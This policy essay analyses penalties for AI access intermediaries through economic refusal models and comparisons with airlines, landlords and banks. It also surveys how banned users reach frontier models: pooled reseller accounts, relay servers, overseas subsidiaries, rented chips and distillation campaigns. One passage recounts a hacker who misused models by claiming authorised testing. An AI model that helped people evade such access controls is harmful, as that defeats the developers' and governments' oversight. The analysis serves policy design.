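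### When should the law penalise a gatekeeper?

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose gatekeeper liability. The examples range from accountants whose clients commit fraud to employers who hire unauthorised immigrants. Kraakman, a legal scholar, set four conditions for it to work:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
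- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Without a penalty, airlines would have too little reason to check documents, since a passenger without a visa pays the same fare as any other. A gateway also earns as much from an ineligible customer as from an eligible one, but it already risks losing access to a model if it breaks the developer's rules. A state penalty would therefore add little where the developer's interests match the public's, for example when a rival uses a gateway to train a copy of the model. It would add more where the developer would lose revenue by enforcing its rules, for example by cutting off a large gateway.

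In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) notes another incentive problem, that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor. This hardly affects an airline, because each traveller brings in little of its revenue. But a data centre may depend on a single customer who rents a thousand chips, and would then be reluctant to ask awkward questions.

Detection also costs airlines less, because they get most of their answers from a scanner and a government database. For an AI intermediary, Kraakman's condition on cost is easiest to meet for rules about nationality, and for rules about ownership when the customer spends enough to pay for tracing the owners. It is hard to meet for an ownership rule that covers hobbyists spending $20 a month, or for a rule about what customers plan to do with a model's answers.

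### The point at which a company refuses

Suppose a gateway earns a margin *m* from each customer and pays a penalty *L* for each ineligible customer it accepts. If *p* is the probability that an applicant is ineligible, accepting the applicant earns *m* and costs *pL* on average. Refusing earns and costs nothing. A gateway that considers only money therefore refuses when:

p > m ÷ L

A government that cares about everyone affected has to count more than the gateway's margin. An eligible customer gains a benefit *b* beyond what they pay, and an ineligible customer causes harm *H*. Accepting the applicant is then worth m + (1 − p)b − pH on average, and society does better to refuse only when that sum is negative:

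p > (m + b) ÷ (H + b)

The figures in this example are invented. The gateway earns $50 a year from each customer, an eligible customer gains $500, and an ineligible one causes $100,000 of harm on average. The average would be $100,000 if one ineligible customer in 10,000 caused a $1 billion disaster and the others did no harm.

If a government set the penalty equal to the harm, the gateway would refuse anyone whose risk of being ineligible was above 0.05 per cent ($50 ÷ $100,000), or one in 2,000. But society would be better off if the gateway refused only people whose risk was above about 0.55 per cent ($550 ÷ $100,500), or one in 183.

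For example, the gateway might receive 1,000 applications from a country where two in every thousand applicants are ineligible. Accepting them all would earn the gateway $50,000, benefit the 998 eligible customers by $499,000 and cause $200,000 of harm, for a net gain to society of $349,000. But the gateway would compare its $50,000 with $200,000 in penalties and refuse all 1,000.

To make the gateway refuse at the same point as society, the government has to choose *L* so that the two thresholds are equal:

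L = m(H + b) ÷ (m + b) = 50 × 100,500 ÷ 550 ≈ $9,136

This penalty is about an eleventh of the harm because the gateway receives only $50 of the $550 gain from serving an eligible customer.

*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) shows how making internet companies liable for their users' copyright violations can lead them to remove lawful material. In its example, a tenth of the photographs on a website infringe copyright. One filter catches half of these and removes no lawful photographs. A stricter filter costs the same and catches 60 per cent, but also removes a tenth of the lawful photographs. A website owner who pays for all the harm chooses the first filter, because the owner also loses the value of any lawful photographs removed. A hosting company that receives a fixed fee chooses the stricter one, because it loses nothing when a customer's lawful photographs are removed.

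Hamdani concludes that reducing the penalty works only if the company loses some money each time it refuses. If refusing costs nothing, even a small penalty makes refusing the better choice. A reduced penalty could work for an auction site, which loses its commission when it removes an item, or for a gateway such as OpenRouter, which takes a percentage of what customers spend. But a university that gives its students free access to a model would lose almost nothing by excluding a student it had doubts about.

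The calculation requires the government to estimate what eligible customers gain, and the right penalty depends heavily on that estimate. If the benefit were $5,000 instead of $500, the penalty would fall from $9,136 to about $1,040. Under strict liability, officials usually need to know only the harm and can leave companies to decide how careful to be, but Hamdani points out that reducing the penalty gives up part of this advantage.

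The other weakness is that even the right penalty does not give the gateway enough reason to investigate. Suppose an applicant has a 1 per cent chance of being ineligible, and a perfect check costs $200. The check is worthwhile for society, because the 99 per cent chance that the applicant is eligible is worth about $544. But the gateway expects to earn only $49.50, so it refuses the applicant without checking. A larger fine would not change this, and a smaller one might lead the gateway to accept the applicant unchecked. A cheaper check would solve the problem, and this is a good argument for the government to provide one.

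### When officials find few of the mistakes

The $9,136 penalty is calculated as if officials find every ineligible customer. Border officers find nearly all the improperly documented passengers that airlines bring, missing some impostors and good forgeries, but nobody inspects a gateway's customers in the same way.

The standard correction, which Hamdani describes, is to divide the penalty by the probability of detection. If officials find 5 per cent of ineligible customers (another invented figure), the penalty has to be $9,136 ÷ 0.05, or about $182,700, to have the same effect. If the government left it at $9,136, a gateway would expect to pay only $457 for each ineligible customer and would accept anyone whose risk was below about 10.9 per cent, which is 20 times the right threshold.

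This correction works much better for large companies than for small ones. For example, a gateway with a million customers, 2,000 of them ineligible, might earn $50 million a year and pay about 100 penalties totaling $18.3 million, which it can budget for. A gateway with 1,000 customers, two of them ineligible, has the same average penalty cost per customer. But it pays nothing in most years, and in about one year in ten it receives a penalty equal to more than three and a half years' margin.

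A cautious owner of the small gateway might refuse every unusual customer or close the business. A less cautious owner might take the risk, since a company with $50,000 in assets can't pay a larger penalty. Its expected penalty for each ineligible customer is then $2,500, and it accepts anyone whose risk of being ineligible is below 2 per cent. The same penalty can therefore make some small gateways too strict and others too careless. Hamdani sets such problems aside by assuming that internet companies can buy insurance or are large public corporations, but neither may be true of a two-person gateway.

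Large penalties would probably push customers towards a few big intermediaries, as OpenAI's approval rule may already do. A regulator might welcome having fewer companies to supervise, but customers would have less choice and might pay more. Penalising companies only for mistakes that are discovered also discourages them from keeping records that would reveal those mistakes.

A government could reduce all these problems by finding more mistakes. If officials found half of the ineligible customers instead of 5 per cent, the penalty could fall to about $18,300. They could audit samples of customers, or pose as ineligible users and open accounts, much as officials test shops by sending in under-age buyers. Test accounts would be especially useful for enforcing an ownership rule, because an official could invent a false ownership chain and see whether the company noticed.

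### Landlords who check immigration status

England's Right to Rent scheme requires private landlords to check that new tenants may legally live in the country. Parliament created it in the Immigration Act 2014, the government piloted it in the West Midlands that year, and it has covered all of England since February 2016. During the period the studies below cover, a landlord who let a home to someone without the right to rent faced a fine of up to £3,000. Since December 2016, a landlord who knows or has reasonable cause to believe that a tenant lacks this right has also risked up to five years in prison.

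On paper, the scheme protects careful landlords well. A landlord who inspects and copies the listed documents before signing the tenancy has a defence against the fine. If the Home Office is holding the tenant's documents, the landlord can ask an online checking service, and may go ahead with the tenancy if the service does not answer within 48 hours.

For *Passport Please* (2017), Patel and Peel emailed landlords and agents in the names of invented tenants who differed in nationality, ethnicity and documents, and analysed 1,708 enquiries. Patel and Peel worked for the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity that opposed the scheme and later challenged it in court. A settled immigrant without British citizenship was 20 per cent more likely than a British citizen to receive a refusal or no reply. Of 108 landlords surveyed, 42 per cent said the scheme had made them less likely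 to let to someone without a British passport.

The result for the official checking service is the most relevant to AI. The researchers sent 150 enquiries from people who asked the landlord to use the service, and 85 per cent got no reply, compared with about half of all enquiries in the study. Only three landlords said explicitly that they would use it. The service protected landlords from a fine, but they still had to fill in a form and wait, and most could find another tenant who had a passport ready.

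The study has several weaknesses, which the government raised in court. Tenants with passports offered a "British passport", while others offered unspecified identification, so landlords may have preferred a clear offer to a vague one. The researchers counted replies to first emails and did not follow any application through to a tenancy. The 2017 data did not show a statistically significant difference between white and ethnic minority British citizens without passports, although the charity's report described the gap as clear racial discrimination. A second test in 2018 did find a significant difference. Of the landlords who had responded well to the white applicant, 25 per cent rejected or ignored the ethnic minority applicant, and only 8 per cent did the reverse.

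The government's own studies found less evidence of discrimination. After the pilot, *Evaluation of the Right to Rent scheme* found mixed differences between white and ethnic minority enquirers, and most agents and landlords did not ask about immigration status at first. Banerjee, Green and Scanlon (2023), in *Right to Rent scheme*, analysed 1,976 test enquiries in England and in Wales, where the scheme does not apply, and found no statistically significant evidence that the scheme caused systematic race discrimination. Ethnic minority enquirers were significantly less likely to receive property details, but there was no evidence that the scheme caused this.

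The government's researchers could not follow enquiries through to a signed tenancy either, partly because of the pandemic. But their survey of 300 landlords supports the idea that checkers avoid difficult cases: 83 per cent felt confident checking a British passport, but only 39 per cent a European identity card. Fourteen per cent said they would not let to a British citizen without a passport. A larger share, 38 per cent, would not let to people receiving housing benefit, so the immigration check was far from the only reason landlords turned people away.

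Discrimination also existed before the scheme. In a randomised trial by Foureaux Koppensteiner and co-authors, callers with foreign accents were 13 per cent less likely to get a viewing from British letting agencies, but the trial did not separate the scheme's effect from ordinary prejudice.

The High Court ruled against the government in March 2019. According to a passage of the judgment quoted by the law firm Leigh Day, the scheme caused landlords to discriminate "where otherwise they would not". In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R* (2020), the Court of Appeal was more cautious about the evidence but agreed that the scheme led some landlords to discriminate against people without British passports, particularly those whose names did not sound British. It thought the effect was limited. Even on the charity's best figures, a tenant in the worst-affected group would on average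 need no more than twice as long to find a home, and only 5 or 6 per cent of landlords in two large surveys had refused an application because of the checks.

That last figure is a poor measure of over-refusal because some of those refusals may have been correct, and it leaves out people whose first enquiry the landlord ignored. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government successfully appeals in 'Right to Rent' case* (2020) reported that the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's ruling and held that the discrimination was justified.

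The High Court had accepted that a landlord acts logically by choosing the tenant with a passport. On appeal, Lord Justice Hickinbottom, who gave the main judgment, objected to calling a knowingly unlawful act "rational" and pointed out that at least half of landlords complied without discriminating. This is a fair correction to the refusal rule, which predicts what a company would do if it considered only money, because many people also consider other things.

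The rule does help explain why landlords were so cautious about a fine of £3,000. In most of England, far more people want to rent than there are homes, so a landlord who refuses one applicant usually loses little or no rent. The margin in the refusal rule is then close to zero, which makes refusing the better choice even when the risk is very small. A gateway can serve nearly unlimited customers, so it loses money on each one it refuses. This suggests that gateways would over-refuse less than landlords under the same expected penalty, although a gateway with a tiny margin per customer would behave much like a landlord.

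### Banks and expensive customers

Anti-money-laundering rules require British banks to check their customers, and banks can close or refuse an account if the risk seems too high. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), studied these decisions after reports that banks had closed accounts because of customers' political views. Its 2023 report, *UK Payment Accounts*, used data from 34 firms. According to an FCA notice, the firms recorded only four cases and four complaints that gave a customer's opinions as the reason. The FCA's follow-up review found no evidence that banks had closed accounts over lawful opinions, though poor records limited what it could establish.

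That review, the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), found more ordinary over-refusals. Some firms refused or closed accounts because of general worries about financial crime among certain groups, or because enhanced checks on those customers would cost too much. Some charities struggled to answer banks' questions, and some people could not open an account because they lacked a common document such as a utility bill. The refusals over the cost of checks resemble the gateway refusing a $50 customer instead of paying for a $200 check.

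Banks do turn away eligible customers, but nobody can say how often, and the FCA did not estimate the number. Most firms gave inactivity or suspected financial crime as the main reasons for closing accounts, and many of those closures must have been justified. Many firms also recorded a large share of their decisions under "other" and had to correct their reasons after looking at the files. The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report* lists compliance costs as a reason in only a small number of cases in the 2023 data.

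British law limits the damage by requiring nine banks to offer a basic account, without an overdraft, to people who do not qualify for an ordinary one. The banks can refuse only for a few reasons, mainly if opening the account would be unlawful or the customer's conduct amounts to an offence. In June 2023 there were about 7.4 million such accounts. The protection is incomplete because several banks did little to tell customers about these accounts, and larger charities have no equivalent right.

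An airline has no safer version of a flight to offer a passenger whose documents are in doubt, but an AI gateway could give a customer whose eligibility is in doubt an older or more restricted model until a check is complete. This would suit rules about dangerous uses, but not a rule that bars a company from every version of a model because of who owns the company.

### Choosing the terms of liability

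The table applies several designs to the invented gateway. Society's threshold is about 0.55 per cent, so a gateway with a lower threshold refuses too many people and one with a higher threshold is too careless.

| Penalty for each ineligible customer | Share of mistakes that officials find | Other terms | Gateway refuses above this risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | All | None | 0.05 per cent |
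| $9,136 | All | None | 0.55 per cent |
| $9,136 | All | Half off for a good record | 1.1 per cent |
| $9,136 | 5 per cent | None | 10.9 per cent |
| $182,700 | 5 per cent | None | 0.55 per cent |
| $182,700 | 5 per cent | Cap of $50,000 per penalty | 2 per cent |
| $100,000 | All | $500 to each eligible person refused | 0.55 per cent |
| $100,000 | All | The same, but one in ten claims it | 0.10 per cent |

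Strict liability works only if the penalty is the right size, and a flat penalty cannot be right for customers of different sizes. A gateway would gain by accepting a customer worth $10,000 to it, even if that customer were certainly ineligible, because the penalty would be only $9,136. Export law partly deals with this by allowing fines of up to twice the value of the transaction.

A diligence rule removes the reason to refuse too many people, as long as the company knows which checks are enough. The Immigration Act's list of documents gives landlords that certainty. When the standard is vague, companies tend to do more than it requires and refuse anyone they still doubt. Hamdani thinks detailed rules give more certainty while technology is changing quickly, but warns that they may be out of date by the time a court applies them. Detailed rules could also lead AI intermediaries to concentrate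 more on escaping liability than on preventing harm, a problem Tuch notes in other gatekeepers.

Hamdani argues that making liability depend on knowledge, as the November 2026 export rule does, largely avoids over-refusal but should come with a duty to monitor, since companies otherwise have a reason not to look.

A cap on penalties protects small companies from ruin but makes them less careful, as the table shows. A cap on the yearly total would be worse in one respect, because a company that had already reached it could accept more ineligible customers without further penalty.

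A penalty discount for a good record rewards care over many customers. The American airline score measures violations against the number of documented visitors carried, so accepting eligible passengers improves an airline's score, but only slightly. An airline with 50 violations among 500,000 visitors would need another 10,000 eligible passengers to make up for one more violation. A discount for AI intermediaries would have to count wrong refusals directly to discourage them.

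**Protection for using an official look-up.** A government could promise that a company owes no penalty if it submits a customer's details and gets an "OK" that proves wrong. This would help small intermediaries most, because it would make the check cheap and remove the risk of a ruinous penalty. Experience with the landlords' checking service suggests that protection is not enough unless the answer also arrives quickly. An airline can get its answer in seconds, while the passenger is at the desk.

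An official look-up would also make the government responsible for more of the errors. If the database wrongly listed an engineer as ineligible, every intermediary would refuse them, so the engineer would need a quick way to correct the record. The protection would also be more useful for some eligibility tests than for others, because a government might know a person's nationality or immigration status but not who owns a company in Cyprus.

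**Liability for wrong refusal.** Suppose the gateway must pay an amount *R* to each eligible person it refuses. Refusing then costs it (1 − p)R on average, and it refuses only when:

p > (m + R) ÷ (L + R)

If *R* equals the customer's lost benefit and *L* equals the harm, the company's threshold is the same as society's. The government would not need to reduce the penalty or know the company's margin. In the example, a $100,000 penalty with $500 in compensation works as well as a $9,136 penalty alone.

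In practice, most people would not claim compensation. If only one in ten did, the gateway would expect to pay $50 for a wrong refusal instead of $500, and its threshold would fall to about 0.10 per cent. A passenger refused at an EU airport can claim up to €600, as the Blue Air case confirmed, and knows that the airline refused and why the flight mattered, whereas a refused AI customer may see only an error message. The company could also blame a technical problem, or avoid claims by never offering its service in countries it considers risky.

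Hamdani suggests requiring internet companies to tell customers when they remove something, which would make mistakes easier to challenge. AI intermediaries could similarly be required to give refused customers a written reason and access to a person who could review the decision. Regulators could check compliance by sending paired test applications, as the landlord studies did, with one from an eligible customer whose documents look unusual and one from an ineligible customer whose documents look normal. They could then base the discount on how often the company decides each type of application correctly.

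## Could ineligible users get access another way?

Penalising a gatekeeper achieves little if the people it refuses can easily go elsewhere, which is why Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability include reliable prevention. Airlines come fairly close to meeting that condition, although some refused travellers turn to lorries and small boats. AI intermediaries are further from meeting it. If a gateway refuses a user, they can buy the same model from an unofficial reseller or download a free one, and a company that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent them in a third country.

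### Unofficial resellers

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, so other people resell them there. These resellers, known as "transfer stations", pool accounts registered abroad and give each customer a separate key. They forward each customer's questions through one of the accounts. The developer sees the reseller's server and the account, but not the customer.

Resellers operate fairly openly. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building resell access, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that such resellers advertise publicly and take payment in yuan. Access from pooled accounts sells for 5 to 30 per cent of the official price, according to Huxiu, because sellers get many of the accounts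 through theft, leaks or discount offers. Some customers may therefore be eligible users who want the lower price.

The best measure of the trade's size comes from Team Cymru, a security company that scans the internet. It confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days, and its count later passed 80,000 (Markovic 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). There may be fewer resellers than servers, because one reseller can run many. The first 10,867 servers were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so no single company could shut down the trade by removing its own customers.

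In one group of 304 servers, Team Cymru saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 for each server. Seventeen servers in the study sent data directly to Anthropic, and they sent 58 times as much as they received. Team Cymru said this could fit automated, large-scale querying, but it could not read the messages. Programmers who send a whole project with each question would also send much more data than they receive.

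The number of accounts suggests a similar scale. Qian reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic described a single network managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts in February 2026, and that a White House memo in April mentioned "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people use these accounts.

Large companies allegedly gained access in other ways. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) cites unnamed Financial Times sources as saying that Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, used workarounds to access Anthropic's coding tool. *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (Free Press Journal) also names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and lists overseas subsidiaries and cloud services among the methods. Anthropic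 said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts. An ownership check could catch a subsidiary, because the subsidiary is the real customer and has a parent company to find, but it would not catch a pooled account whose registered holder is eligible and sells access to others.

### What the resellers' customers received

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unofficial resellers supply the models they advertise. They started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of these, 92 used language models through an API, 21 of them through an unofficial service. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, looked for further services in those projects, and repeated this until they found no more. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers that had used them.

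They then tested eight models on each of three popular services and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. The largest gap in accuracy was 47.21 percentage points, on a set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of them correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Many other gaps were much smaller. On mathematics and science questions, the most faithful service averaged 2.64 points below the official APIs.

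The researchers also used fingerprinting, in which they sent a model probing questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. The method was right 96 per cent of the time when the researchers tested it on services they had set up themselves.

The two main figures describe different problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services but did badly on the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Sorting their 24 results by what the answers resembled shows more clearly what customers were buying.

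| What the answers resembled | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The advertised model | 10 |
| The advertised model, but with unusually different answers | 3 |
| A larger or newer model from the same company | 4 |
| An older or weaker model from the same company | 3 |
| Another company's free model | 4 |

Eighteen of the combinations involved American models, and in fifteen of those the answers resembled a model from the right company. Most customers who paid for an American model therefore probably got one, though not always the one they ordered. But two of the three services sold "GPT-5" whose answers resembled a small Chinese model that the customer could have downloaded for free.

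These results may not describe the whole trade. Zhang and colleagues found the services through academic papers, and criminals may use other resellers. The team also tested only three services, in late 2025.

The audit's findings about who handles the traffic are more troubling. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A government could not easily fine operators like these, so any penalty would have to fall on the company that supplied the accounts, which may be the developer itself.

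A reseller can also read and alter whatever passes through it. Huxiu describes another study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, which tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine relays inserted malicious code into their answers, 17 tried to steal decoy Amazon credentials planted by the researchers, and one stole cryptocurrency. A hospital or bank would have good reason to avoid such services, but a student, or a criminal with little to lose, might accept the risk.

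### Renting chips in third countries

IAPS estimated China's rented computing power without identifying the companies involved, but newspapers have described some cases. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the company had access to about 2,400. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would get access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

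US rules generally allowed such rentals at the time. A similar rental would now probably need a licence under the November 2026 rule. Blackwell chips are faster than H100s, and even 2,300 H100s would total about 36 million units of processing performance, three times the threshold.

Closing this route could make a difference, because the alternatives are poor. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party links China's weakness in making chips to its "dependence on foreign cloud compute", and says that gaps in US policy and enforcement have left this weakness largely unexploited. CNAS (2026), a think tank, lists other ways Chinese companies can close the gap, including smuggling chips, producing their own, industrial espionage and training models on the answers of American models. A company can't switch to these as quickly as a chatbot user can switch gateways,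 and thousands of chips in a data centre are harder to hide than an account on a website.

### Models that need no intermediary

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model without an account, so their questions don't pass through a gateway or the developer. The largest models need expensive servers, but many companies will host them for a fee. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies that have been downloaded.

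In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that American companies had lost the lead in open models to Chinese companies, whose free models were "good enough for many applications". In September, *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) described Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as within reach of the American frontier.

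A model that is months behind another can be further behind on some tasks than on others. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes an independent evaluation that compared the earlier Kimi 2.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had come out one to two months before it. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. That gap matters more than the average one because governments worry most about models' ability to find new flaws.

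Attackers already use both free models and resold access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026). According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to widely available hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It did not say how many attackers used each. It said these tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

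### Is a check that people can avoid still worth having?

Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, thinks that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer. He describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker claimed the work was authorised testing, and the models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren believes the same person could now do as well with a free model run locally.

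This is a strong argument against using access checks to control ordinary hacking. The Ethiopian case also shows that even a perfect check on nationality or ownership can miss the danger, because it would not have revealed what the user was doing. Requiring users to prove they were authorised to do security testing might have revealed it, but only on models available solely through a company.

The availability of free models is a weaker argument against checks on the strongest models. Until a comparable free model exists, a refused user has to settle for a worse one or find a reseller. Approved defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws, which is the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A few months can help a software company repair a newly discovered flaw, but they do little for an organisation that has left a known flaw open for years. The NCSC's account suggests that many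 attacks exploit known flaws that were left unfixed.

The refusal formula can take other routes into account. Suppose that *q* is the chance that a refused ineligible user gets equally useful access elsewhere. Refusing then prevents only (1 − q)H of the harm, and society does better to refuse when:

p > (m + b) ÷ ((1 − q)H + b)

The invented gateway from earlier earns $50 from each customer, gives each eligible one $500 of benefit and risks $100,000 of harm from each ineligible one. Society's threshold for refusing a user was about a 0.55 per cent chance that the user is ineligible. If nine in ten refused users find another route, the threshold rises to about 5.2 per cent ($550 ÷ $10,500), and the penalty that gives the gateway the same threshold falls from $9,136 to about $955. Easier access elsewhere therefore justifies a smaller penalty and fewer refusals. Checks may still be worthwhile,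 but refusing achieves nothing if every refused user has an equally good alternative.

Eligible users who are refused also have alternatives, usually better ones, such as another gateway. If a refusal cost them only $50, the threshold would be about 1 per cent. The formula therefore favours strict checks where ineligible users have few alternatives and eligible users have many. Ineligible users have few alternatives to a newly released frontier model, but eligible users may not have many either, because only the developer and its approved partners offer it.

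As *q* rises, a check on a particular model loses its value, so a rule that named Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would become less useful over time. A rule could instead cover only models well ahead of the best free alternative, and its coverage would then change automatically as the alternatives improved. Someone would have to measure that lead regularly, and separately for each dangerous ability.

Free models may also depend partly on the access that checks are meant to prevent. Developers can improve them by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of closed models. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since late 2024. They say Moonshot AI used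 a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic has separately accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

If the accusations are right, better checks would keep out individual users and also slow the development of the free alternatives. It is hard to say by how much, because the accused companies also do their own research. According to the advisory, they spread their requests across developers' own APIs, cloud companies and other intermediaries, and switch automatically when one blocks them. Careful checks by one provider would therefore achieve little unless the others were careful too.

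### No flight home

An airline's mistake has limited effects because each ticket carries one person, whose face the gate agent can compare with the passport, and an officer checks again on arrival. If the officer refuses entry, the airline flies the passenger back, leaving the destination country in roughly the same position as if the check-in agent had refused boarding.

Unlike an airline seat, an AI account keeps working for months after the check, and dozens of people can use it at once. Even a perfect check would approve an eligible person with a genuine passport who later shared the account with ineligible users. Closing the account does not retrieve the code, instructions or training data that its users have already saved.

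Developers therefore need to keep monitoring accounts after the sign-up check. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. These are reasonable signs of a shared account, but a programmer who runs AI agents overnight may show them too.

Requiring an airline to return an improperly documented passenger at its own expense gives it a reason to prevent mistakes and also undoes most of the damage. No remedy for improper AI access does both. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's approval rule, which requires gateways to investigate violations and help enforce bans at their own expense. Bans stop further use of the banned accounts, but a reseller with thousands of spare accounts loses little.

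A government could also charge an intermediary for each day that an ineligible account stayed open after a credible warning, just as detention costs build up by the day. The warning might be a list of relay addresses from a company like Team Cymru, which already shares its findings with AI developers. The charge would punish delay rather than an honest mistake at sign-up. Intermediaries would also be tempted to close any account that drew a complaint, so they would need a safe way to restrict an account while they investigated.

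Having to repay the customer's fees, as airlines must repay the fare under American law, would matter more for chips than for models. A gateway would lose perhaps $50, but the data centre in the earlier example would lose the $21.9 million it charged for a year's rental.

Compute providers can also partly reverse a mistaken approval. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so a provider that discovers halfway through that a customer's real owner is ineligible can stop the work and block the customer from downloading the unfinished model. This is the closest equivalent to putting a passenger on the next flight home, though the customer may already have downloaded an earlier copy.

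To counter distillation, the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected offenders to make them less useful. The developer can do this before it sends the answers, after which it can't recover them. But the people running some of the campaigns already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, and an eligible user whom the developer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. That user could not appeal, because the developer would first have to reveal its suspicion.

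A state can instead act against products that others build with a frontier model's answers. Dagher reports that the White House began weighing a ban on businesses' use of Chinese models after the release of Kimi K3. A ban would reduce what a company could earn in the United States from a model distilled from those answers, but it would not remove copies in other countries. Its cost would fall mainly on American businesses that had chosen a cheap model, rather than on the intermediaries that had let ineligible users get the answers.
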